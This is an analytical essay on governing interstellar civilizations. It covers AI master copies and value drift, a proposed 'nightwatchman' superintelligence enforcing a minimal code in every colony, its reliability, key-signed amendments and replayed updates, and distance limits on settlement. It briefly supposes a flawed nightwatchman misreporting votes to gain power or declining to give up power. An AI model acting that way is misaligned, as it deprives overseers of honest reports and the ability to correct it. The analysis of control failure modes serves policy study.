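| Ask the original master without a briefing | 75 percent | Build |
| Ask the original master with both records | 37.5 percent | Don't build |
| Vote by number of copies | Whatever the larger lineage believes | Build, unless B outgrows A |

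It would make sense to pool evidence about facts and consult the original master about what the goal means. Finnveden and colleagues say the rules could be fixed in advance but don't propose any. A lineage that has edited its master may also have edited the rules. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill thinks plausible, the losing side could go home and ignore the decision.

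### If the original goals were mistaken

All these methods preserve the founders' goals, whether good or bad. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards could block changes that come from learning and reflection as well as from corruption. An institution that feared drift enough might even forbid philosophy. They also say that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of most of the future's potential value.

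The founders might believe, for example, that deletion does an AI no harm, and write this into the master. Four thousand years later, some of a colony's AIs find good evidence that deletion does serious harm. The colony consults a fresh copy of the original, which sees that these AIs reject something the founders were sure of. It concludes that they have drifted and has them deleted and replaced, which destroys the only minds that noticed the mistake. Finnveden and colleagues concede that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AIs might matter morally too.

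MacAskill worries that designing new minds could end moral progress. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones have better ideas. If morality advances in a similar way, it needs newcomers who don't automatically agree with their elders, and a civilization that makes every new AI from one master copy won't have any.

Identical colonies can also all fail in the same way. DragonGod points out that spreading to other stars protects a civilization against most outside threats, but not against a danger that comes from how all its colonies behave. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the founders' goals are disastrous. If every colony copies them perfectly, there is a 10 percent chance of disaster everywhere. If 1,000 lineages each had an independent 10 percent chance of disastrous goals, about 100 would fail, and the other 900 would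 survive and could learn from the failures. The expected number of disasters is the same, but a total loss becomes almost impossible. But drift doesn't guarantee these odds, because lineages that change at random could easily end up with worse goals than the founders'.

The founders could leave room for correction. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. DragonGod suggests that the civilization reflect for a very long time before writing a permanent constitution, and then let colonies differ within the constitution's limits.

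Colonies that reflect on morality separately, with different evidence, may reach different conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues accept that everyone who thinks hard enough about it might eventually agree, in which case the founders could safely leave the question open. If the colonies don't agree, letting them correct the founders' mistakes also lets them become separate lineages.

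## An enforcer in every colony

A civilization might not need its colonies to share the same goals. They could differ in religion, government and even the masters they copy their AIs from, as long as something in each colony enforced a few common rules. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes giving this job to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that travels with the colony's first equipment. Unlike Nestares Marín, who reached Potosí years after the fraud began, the nightwatchman would be in place before the first colonist.

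The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. Eric Neyman, an AI researcher, borrowed it in 2025 for *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, in which a superintelligence keeps the peace on Earth. It would stop invasions and bioterrorism, prevent anyone from building a rival to it, and block countries from sending probes to claim parts of space too early. Neyman thought of it as transitional, and a consensus of the world's major powers could change its duties or retire it.

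*AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project published as a recommendation in July 2026, includes a nightwatchman on a spacecraft. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and humanity then divides up space. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized it as a call to slow everything down. The group confined space to an epilogue and a supplement because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it feared that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. The supplement on space governance mentions the nightwatchman only in passing, as one way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others.

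Forethought turned that remark into a plan. The plan's code has three rules: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical amounts of suffering. Beyond that, colonists would govern themselves as they wished. The enforcer has to be local because punishment from another star would come too late. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took from England to Australia. Spain held its empire together with letters that took two to four times as long, so three months is not a firm limit, but nobody has governed anything across a delay of centuries.

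### What the nightwatchman would do

The nightwatchman's first task is to stay in charge. Forethought wants it to keep a "decisive strategic advantage", which here means enough power to defeat everybody else in the colony combined. This is easy on the first day, when it controls the only factory, but gets harder as the colony grows. Suppose the nightwatchman starts with 1,000 times as much computing power as the rest of the colony. If the rest doubles its computing power every year and the nightwatchman adds none, the rest will catch up within ten years. The nightwatchman must therefore limit growth or take a share of whatever the colony builds.

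The enforcer would also inspect every new superintelligence and allow only those that support it or can't interfere with it. Neyman's night watchman would keep improving itself so that it could safely let other AIs become more capable too. This is a problem in space, because a night watchman that has redesigned itself is no longer the program its designers checked, and each of a million colonies could end up with a different version. Forethought suggests delaying expansion until technology is nearly mature, so that the designers know which dangers to guard against. Waiting would also reduce the redesign problem, since neither the colonists nor the night watchman would have much left to invent.

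No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, so supervision would spread as far as the colonists did. The nightwatchman would also block launches that broke any limits on wasteful racing. Forethought would exempt very slow probes and those that can't replicate, but the rule has to be in force before the launch of the first probe that could win a race for space. If an unsupervised probe leaves at 0.99*c* and a nightwatchman follows 100 years later at 0.999*c*, the nightwatchman needs 11,000 years to catch up. By then the probe could have founded colonies able to defend themselves.

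Inside the colony, the nightwatchman would monitor for prohibited activities. Forethought compares this to "freedom tags", Bostrom's idea of surveillance devices for every individual, but hopes that monitoring large-scale industry will be enough. That seems plausible for fast probes and superweapons, which probably take a lot of equipment. It is less plausible for suffering, because a computer running suffering minds may look just like one running happy minds. To enforce a rule against suffering, the nightwatchman would have to know what the colony's large computers were computing.

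Colonists could also ask the nightwatchman to enforce their contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, while Andy in Andromeda runs copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for about 2.5 million years before he finds out. If each galaxy has a nightwatchman, the one in Andromeda can make Andy comply. Earl can judge how it will behave by studying the copy at home, so having one design everywhere partly makes up for the lack of communication. He still has to trust that the copy in Andromeda hasn't changed.

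Forethought tentatively suggests that the nightwatchman could also collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens. Legitimate authorities could update its rules, for instance after a vote or the discovery of a new danger. Once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of one another's reach, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off.

### A master the colony can't edit

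Under this plan, the nightwatchman copies itself for every departing probe without asking home, but only whoever wrote its code and whoever may lawfully amend it can decide what its master contains. The colonists can keep, edit and copy masters of their own, as long as the results pass inspection. Every master in a colony except the nightwatchman's would therefore be free to drift.

The nightwatchmen would run identical code and the colonists would obey three rules, but nobody would need to share a goal. A colony could change its values completely over 10,000 years without anyone having to correct it. Bostrom's broad definition would probably count such a civilization as a singleton, even without a capital, because the same code would control every colony. Selection couldn't act on the nightwatchmen while they stayed identical, and they would prevent colonists from gaining an advantage by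 expanding faster than the rules allowed.

The nightwatchmen of the two settlements that want the same comet would agree that it belongs to its owner, but they would also need the same record of who owns it. If the civilization divided everything up before departure, both would have brought that record with them. If a comet belongs to whoever lands on it first, each nightwatchman might protect its own colony's claim until it heard from the other.

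### How rarely it could fail

Forethought asks for 100 percent reliability, and explains in a note that this means an expected number of failures well below one across all civilizations and the whole future. If *N* colonies each have an independent chance *p* of losing their nightwatchman, the expected number of failures is *Np*, and the chance that none fails is about e^(−*Np*).

The Milky Way has roughly 10¹¹ star systems. If each has a nightwatchman with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, about 100 will fail, and the chance that none will is less than 1 in 10⁴³. To reduce the expected number of failures to 0.01, each nightwatchman's chance of failure would have to be one in 10¹³. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach about four billion galaxies. If each galaxy had 10¹¹ systems, meeting the same target would require a failure chance of one in 4 × 10²².

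Those chances have to cover a nightwatchman's entire working life. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that, for some risks, a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century. If each of 100 billion systems in the Milky Way had a nightwatchman for ten billion years, keeping the expected number of failures across the galaxy to 0.01 would require each nightwatchman to have at most a 10⁻²¹ chance of failing per century.

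A nightwatchman's failure leads to disaster only if somebody takes advantage of it. If only one colony in 1,000 ever had people willing and able to do so, 100 random failures would have about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one disaster. But the failures might not be random, because colonists who hate being supervised could spend millions of years looking for a way around the nightwatchman.

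Testing can't establish reliability like this. If designers ran a million simulated colonies without a failure, they could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below about 3 in a million. To show that it was below 10⁻¹³, they would need 30 trillion clean runs, and even those wouldn't cover a trick that the simulated colonists hadn't thought of. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) can provide the reliability needed, but accepts that perfect reliability is out of reach today.

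### One design or many

Identical nightwatchmen would share any flaw in their design, much as identical colonies would share the founders' mistakes. Such a flaw would be especially dangerous because each nightwatchman is the strongest agent in its colony. A colony that discovered how to defeat its nightwatchman could also broadcast the method to the others.

Forethought suggests building nightwatchmen in very different ways to enforce the same code, but notes that this raises the chance that at least one design is bad. Suppose each design independently has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, and the civilization divides its colonies equally among the designs.

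| Designs in use | Chance that some colonies have a flawed nightwatchman | Chance that all do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 | 2 percent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 9.6 percent | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 63 percent | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |

The average share of colonies with a flawed nightwatchman is 1 percent in every row, so the best row depends on the harm. Suffering stays in the colony that causes it, so using ten designs would almost eliminate the chance of it going unchecked in all colonies at once. But if a single colony could set off a disaster that destroyed all the others, one flawed design would be enough to allow it, and having at least one is nearly ten times as likely with ten designs as with one.

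The civilization could do better by putting several designs in each colony. If every colony had the same three and acted on a majority vote, the vote could go wrong only if two designs were flawed, which has a 0.03 percent chance. Neyman considers similar arrangements for Earth. One system could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision was within the night watchman's remit, and a third could carry it out. Or an American and a Chinese night watchman could oversee each other.

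A vote among the three nightwatchmen, like the vote among fresh copies of a master, wouldn't correct a mistake shared by all three designs, such as a wrong definition of suffering. The three would also need a way to settle disputes, since nightwatchmen strong enough to restrain one another would be strong enough to start a war.

### Who may change the code

Forethought leaves open who the "legitimate authorities" are. Neyman warns against naming the United States and China in the amendment rule for his night watchman on Earth, because they might not matter in 10 or 100 years. A rule that named the home system would have the same weakness over a million years, because the home system might be conquered or empty by then.

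Forethought's example is a vote by everyone. This avoids naming an authority, but a vote across the Milky Way would take at least 100,000 years, and colonies could try to win it by making extra copies of their citizens. Every colony has a nightwatchman that could count its voters honestly. But the nightwatchmen would be reporting votes on their own powers, and a flawed one might report whatever result gave it more power.

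Each nightwatchman also needs a way to recognise a genuine update. It could carry a key for checking the authority's digital signature. If a single secret key at home produced that signature, anybody who stole it could command the strongest agent in every colony. It would be safer to keep ten secret keys in different systems and require seven signatures. If a thief had an independent 1 percent chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting seven would be about one in a trillion. But if each key also had a 10 percent chance of being lost, there would be a 1.3 percent chance that fewer than seven remained, and then nobody could ever amend the code again. The signature method would also have to withstand a million years of advances in mathematics.

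Old updates are also dangerous, because their signatures are valid. Somebody could record a message that relaxed a rule and resend it after the authority had tightened the rule. If each update has a number and identifies the one before it, a nightwatchman can refuse anything older than the version it already has. It still can't tell whether a newer update is on the way, or whether the authority still exists. A message from 50,000 light-years away could come from a government that fell a year after sending it. If a conqueror captures seven keyholders, the updates they sign will pass every technical test.

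The nightwatchman can also check an update by its content. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so if a message warns that some experiment could destroy the universe, the nightwatchman can ban the experiment at once and work through the theory itself. It could safely accept such a warning from a stranger if the ban lapsed when the theory proved wrong. The warning would have to go only to the nightwatchmen, since it might also tell a reckless colony how to destroy the universe. A claim that most colonies have voted to forbid something is much harder to check, because nothing in the local system can confirm it. Forethought expects few scientific updates, since civilization should know the main dangers before it expands. Most updates would then be political, and so easier to fake.

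A quarrel at home could also divide the nightwatchmen. If two governments each held five of the ten keys, neither could provide the seven signatures needed to update the code. If five signatures were enough, both governments could send valid updates. Some colonies would follow one government and the rest the other, so the nightwatchmen would split into two lineages enforcing different laws.

### What the code would make permanent

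The first drawback Forethought lists is that the plan could lock in a bad code. If the code covers too much and is hard to change, it could end moral progress. Covering too little or being easy to change would let dangerous colonies get around it. Forethought wants any final version to be adopted only after careful reflection.

Even respect for property could lock in inequality. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that the scenario lets people trade claims on space for wealth on Earth, so whoever was rich when advanced AI arrived could own galaxies forever. It estimates that someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one, because their usable energy would last that much longer. The essay doesn't discuss nightwatchmen, but they would make the problem worse. On Earth, people can overturn an unfair division of property through reform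 or revolt. Nightwatchmen would prevent revolt, and they would also prevent reform unless the code provided for it.

The essay proposes either banning the sale of shares of space or handing out space gradually, in shells 1,000 light-years thick. According to the essay, *AI 2040* considered a similar schedule, with a tenth of the resources going out at once, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Gradual distribution leaves time to correct mistakes but makes the nightwatchmen depend on news from home. If the frontier moves at half the speed of light, it reaches the shell that begins 2,000 light-years out in year 4,000. Home would have to decide by year 2,000 who gets that shell, because the decision would take 2,000 years to arrive.

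The scenario in *AI 2040* forbids slavery and torture everywhere. One commenter objected that such laws were "nowhere near sufficient" and not very well defined, and another noted that the supplement acknowledges superintelligences might have to work out the exact limits. Commenters also asked what would stop a believer from telling an AI to keep him faithful to his religion forever. One suggestion was a universal rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up. Forethought's three rules include nothing like that, so a nightwatchman would let a colony lock itself into a creed. Adding a rule for every such case would lengthen the code and give the nightwatchman far more to judge.

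Neyman hoped that his night watchman would let humanity postpone the hard decisions. A commenter on his post doubted this, because the threat of war as a last resort shapes what countries agree to today. If a night watchman bans war, something else has to determine what happens when negotiations fail. Everyone on Earth could keep what they already own, but most of space has no owner, so the designers might have to settle who gets it before they switch the night watchman on.

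*Celestial Anarchy* argues that people on Earth have enforced property rights privately where no government did, and that they could do the same in space. This weakens the case for a nightwatchman that protects trade, at least at distances where traders can still respond to one another. It does little to weaken the case for enforcing the other two rules, because nobody can opt out of the destruction of the universe the way a merchant can refuse to deal with a cheat.

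Forethought concedes that its plan conflicts with some ideas of freedom, self-determination and privacy. It wouldn't trust any present government with so much surveillance, because a system that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It would match the strictness of enforcement to the possible harm, tolerating some tax evasion but nothing that might destroy the universe. It also points to research on structured transparency, which aims to let an inspector learn one agreed fact, such as whether a factory is building a weapon, and nothing else.

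All of this depends on strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Forethought calls this condition a crux and would probably oppose its own plan without it. Such guarantees are easier to imagine for some rules than others. "No probe leaves without a copy" concerns physical objects that the nightwatchman can inspect and count. "No astronomical suffering" requires it to decide which computations are minds and which of those minds are in pain. A proof could show that the program applies its definition of suffering correctly, but not that the definition is right.

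### Switching the nightwatchmen off

Forethought would limit the loss of freedom by making the nightwatchmen temporary. Once all reachable systems are settled and the expansion of the universe has separated the galaxies, a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. Separation takes about 125 billion years for a galaxy now 10 million light-years away, roughly the distance to the nearest ones outside our own group. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years. If a civilization lasted ten trillion years and its population stayed constant, only a little over 1 percent of its lives would fall under the nightwatchmen. The share would be smaller still if the civilization lay dormant for the first few billion years to save its energy for when the universe is colder, as some researchers have proposed.

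The nightwatchmen would have to give up their power on schedule, and nobody would be strong enough to force them. If they did give it up, colonies in the same galaxy could still reach one another, so a colony that found a way to destroy everything around it could destroy a hundred billion systems. Forethought accepts this risk because other galaxies would survive, and it admits that without nightwatchmen, nothing would prevent a colony from creating suffering. Keeping the nightwatchmen in power would avoid both dangers, but if a galaxy's nightwatchmen went wrong, nobody outside the galaxy could ever correct them.

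## Keeping settlements close to the centre

Under the nightwatchman plan, the centre sends an enforcer to govern distant colonies because it can't govern them itself. A more cautious civilization could settle only the stars near home. The centre could then keep the final say over every master copy, and nobody would have to trust an enforcer that had been out of contact for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues were most confident of lasting stability for a civilization that stays on Earth, and one limited to a few nearby systems might be the next most stable.

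### How near is near enough

Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, asks what would limit a government's rule in space. Existing law leaves governments considerable power. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but they keep jurisdiction over the people and equipment they launch and ownership of what they build there. States must also continuously supervise their private companies' missions, and they may inspect one another's installations after giving reasonable notice.

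Distance makes these powers hard to use. A settlement on Mars could get supplies from Earth about every 26 months, but an interstellar one would have to support itself, so the centre couldn't threaten to cut off its supplies. Haqq-Misra thinks that inspection visits may be infeasible and that communication delays may force some autonomy on any interstellar mission. An inspector travelling 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light would take 100 years to arrive. A radio notice sent on the day of departure would arrive in 10 years, giving the colony 90 years to prepare.

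Haqq-Misra names no distance at which rule breaks down, so the limit depends on how long the centre will wait for an answer. Spain waited one to two years, which gives a radius of half a light-year to one light-year, and no other star is that close. The table assumes 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, a rough figure for the Sun's neighbourhood, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

| Longest round trip | Radius | Stars inside | Share of the galaxy's stars |
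|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 light-year | The Sun | One in 100 billion |
| 20 years | 10 light-years | About 17 | One in 6 billion |
| 200 years | 100 light-years | About 17,000 | One in 6 million |

The estimate is a little high for the 10-light-year sphere, where astronomers know of 11 stars besides the Sun. The total for the galaxy may be too low. Nautilus' *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* gives a few hundred billion stars, which would make the shares smaller. Accepting ten times the delay brings in a thousand times as many stars, at least until the sphere is wider than the galaxy's disc is thick. If we treat the galaxy as a flat disc with evenly spread stars, a region containing 1 percent of them would have a radius of about 5,000 light-years, and a signal would take about 10,000 years to travel from the centre to the edge and back.

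Even 10 light-years may be too far, because a colony that doubles its population every year would grow about a millionfold while a signal made the 20-year round trip. Haqq-Misra expects the limits of life support to eventually stop human populations in space from growing, but AIs need only hardware and power. The centre would therefore have to limit how fast its colonies grow as well as how far away they are. It might also have to limit how fast they think, since faster minds can drift further between corrections.

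### Why a government might ban distant colonies

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a strong central government would be tempted to impose such a limit. Humans have enforced norms in larger and larger groups, from bands of foragers to modern states, which already apply many global norms through local laws. He expects this trend to continue until a fairly strong world government forms, perhaps within a few centuries. People would want it to manage economic competition, overpopulation and the drift of their descendants' values, especially once artificial life had sped up natural selection.

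Independent colonies could undo all of that. One might let its population explode or its values drift, and another might drive industries at home out of business. Colonies would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government. The government could try to control them tightly, but colonists could take part in decisions as equals only if everybody else waited for their messages. Control would also have to work everywhere, because one group that escaped and kept expanding could cancel every success elsewhere. Hanson thinks this problem gets worse as colonies multiply, spread out and acquire better technology. Banning colonies beyond some manageable distance would be simpler.

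Hanson came to this partly by thinking about UFOs. He reasons that if any of them are alien craft, their makers must have stopped their own kind from expanding for millions of years. That would be the only known example of a successful ban. But he isn't confident that UFOs are aliens, and the rest of his argument doesn't depend on them.

Haqq-Misra is more doubtful about world government. He expects the major spacefaring states to oppose any new body with power over them, and too few of them to join new space treaties for the treaties to matter. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which called for an international regime to govern lunar resources, has 17 parties, none of which can launch a spacecraft. He calls this a working hypothesis and allows that politics could change. Both he and Hanson could be right, since he is describing today's states and Hanson is looking centuries ahead. In that case,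 the first ships might leave before anyone could forbid it, and a later world government would first have to chase them to enforce its ban.

### Bringing the resources home

A civilization could use distant stars without settling them. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, a post for Arb Research, suggests sending machines to collect energy and materials and ship them home. The machines would have to be unable to found a self-sufficient settlement, or the government would have to trust them not to.

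A government that wants power gains nothing from a colony it can't govern, however loyal the first settlers are. A government with another goal, such as maximizing the number of happy lives, would gain more from settlement, because using resources where they are is more efficient. It might still accept the waste of keeping settlements close if it feared that the settlers' values would change. According to the post, though, the values of the government's own successors might change too. The post was written by someone with no scientific background after only a couple of days' thought, though a colleague with aerospace expertise saw no obstacle in principle.

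The post gives no figure for the waste, but it could be large. Accelerating a kilogram of hydrogen to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 70 percent of the energy the hydrogen would release by fusing into helium, and the cargo still has to brake. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the launch takes less than 1 percent, but a shipment from 100 light-years away takes 10,000 years to arrive. A government would ship hydrogen this slowly only if it expected to still exist when the shipment arrived. Sending the energy by laser would be quicker, but an infrared beam from a mirror one kilometre wide would spread to about 2 million kilometres after 100 light-years, which is wider than the Sun.

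The machines are the harder problem. According to the post, the idea is especially attractive if they can copy themselves and move on to further stars. But a machine that can do that carries a master and the authority to copy from it, which is what the centre wanted to keep close. A simple machine with a fixed program, like the ones Ellery would build with rope memory, would be less likely to set up on its own, but also less able to cope with an unfamiliar star. Mining equipment is also harder to defend than an established colony, as the post concedes, and anybody who got past the limit might find factories already built.

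### How one colony could endanger the rest

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) argues that everyone would be safer if nobody settled other stars until much better safeguards existed. Stone is worried about disasters that spread from wherever they start, such as vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a sufficiently energetic experiment might tip a small region into a more stable one. That region would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Other such disasters could come from hostile self-replicating probes or strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone puts the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50 percent and gives strange matter 20 percent, but suspects that at least half of these dangers are still unknown.

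More settlements protect a civilization against an asteroid, but they also create more places where one of these disasters could begin. If each of *N* independent systems has a chance *p* per century of starting one, the chance that it has happened after *t* centuries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

With *p* at one in a trillion and 100 billion systems, the chance reaches 63 percent after 1,000 years. With only the 17,000 systems inside the larger limit, it takes about 6 billion years to reach the same level. The motive hardly affects the calculation, though Stone thinks the most likely one is a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale.

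Toby Ord replied with a simple model that includes both effects. Each settlement has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everybody, and any surviving settlement can restore the others. For a small number *n* of settlements, the chance that the civilization ends in a given century is roughly 0.1ⁿ + *n*/1,000,000.

| Settlements | Chance that the civilization ends in a century |
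|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent |
| 6 | 0.0007 percent |
| 17 | 0.0017 percent |
| 17,000 | 1.7 percent |
| 1 million | 63 percent |

In Ord's model, six settlements is the safest number, and a 10-light-year limit comes close to that. Ord chose the inputs arbitrarily, so the exact number means little, but the model shows that a civilization could be safer with a handful of systems than with one or a million.

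One reader of Stone's post objected that a superintelligence would almost certainly exist before any interstellar civilization did. It would govern every colonized region, so nobody inside could start a disaster, and distributed backups would let it restore whatever a local accident destroyed. Stone agreed that a superintelligence would come before a whole interstellar civilization, but thought the first ship might leave before the superintelligence existed. The reader's proposal amounts to putting an enforcer in every colony. Stone's requirements for such a system include knowing every route to disaster and watching all of them, which Stone compares to being God.

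The dangers may also be smaller than the formula suggests. If no technology can trigger vacuum decay, *p* is zero for that disaster and extra colonies add no risk of it. Another reader pointed out that the 50 percent came from a survey question about whether decay was possible in principle, and that the odds of anyone being able to cause it were much lower in the same survey. This reader also thought defenders would have the advantage in a war between stars. An attacker aiming a laser at a habitat 10 light-years away sees where it was 10 years ago, and the beam takes another 10 years to arrive, so a habitat that keeps moving unpredictably is hard to hit. Stone expects attackers to win in the end, but admits that few people Stone has discussed it with agree.

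The formula's assumption of independence is especially doubtful for colonies that share a master copy. No faithful colony will attempt an experiment that the master would never attempt, and if the master would attempt it, one colony is almost as dangerous as a billion. Accidents are different, as Ord notes, because even well-coordinated colonies with good aims can have them.

### Holding the limit

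A ban has to stop every group that wants to leave, for as long as the civilization lasts. One reader of *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* commented that people escape even from North Korea, and asked what sort of tyranny could prevent every escape forever. For a ban to have a 99 percent chance of lasting a billion years, the chance of a successful escape could be no more than one in 100 billion each year. If that chance were divided evenly among 17,000 systems, each system's share would be about one in 1.7 quadrillion a year. The smaller limit is easier to enforce because there are a thousandth as many places to watch.

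Preventing launches would probably require guards in every system, and these are the local enforcers that the limit was supposed to replace. There would be fewer of them, though, and the centre could check on them every few decades or centuries.

Anyone who escaped would have the rest of the galaxy to themselves. At a tenth of the speed of light, their descendants could fill it in about a million years, and they would then have millions of times the centre's resources. Hanson grants that a civilization that bans expansion would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one. He puts that meeting perhaps a billion years away and expects rulers to worry about nearer problems, or to tell themselves that no such aliens exist. But the centre's own fugitives could become the expanding civilization much sooner. A limit also doesn't protect against vacuum decay started by somebody else.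 Stone thinks that if aliens exist, they will probably trigger such a disaster whatever we do.

A limit on how far settlements can be from the centre also keeps everyone within reach of its rulers, which is dangerous if those rulers are cruel. Nautilus gives as one reason to settle the galaxy that a single tyranny would be hard to maintain across such distances.

The limit would also mean giving up resources. A civilization inside it wouldn't be poor, since Nautilus estimates that a Dyson swarm collecting the Sun's light would alone supply a billion times more energy than we could get from Earth. But somebody who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good would see a 100-light-year limit as giving up nearly everything. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* makes a related complaint in reply to the writer Phil Torres, who had argued that colonizing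 space would have terrible consequences. It warns that people might take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

A civilization would lose far less by delaying interstellar settlement than by banning it permanently. The expansion of the universe removes roughly one part in 6 billion of the reachable volume each year, so waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of it. A delay is also closer to what Stone wants, which is to avoid interstellar travel until somebody has solved the problem of governing it. The ban would still have to hold during the wait, and the central authorities would have the power to lift it. If Hanson is right, they would lose status as soon as the colonies became independent.
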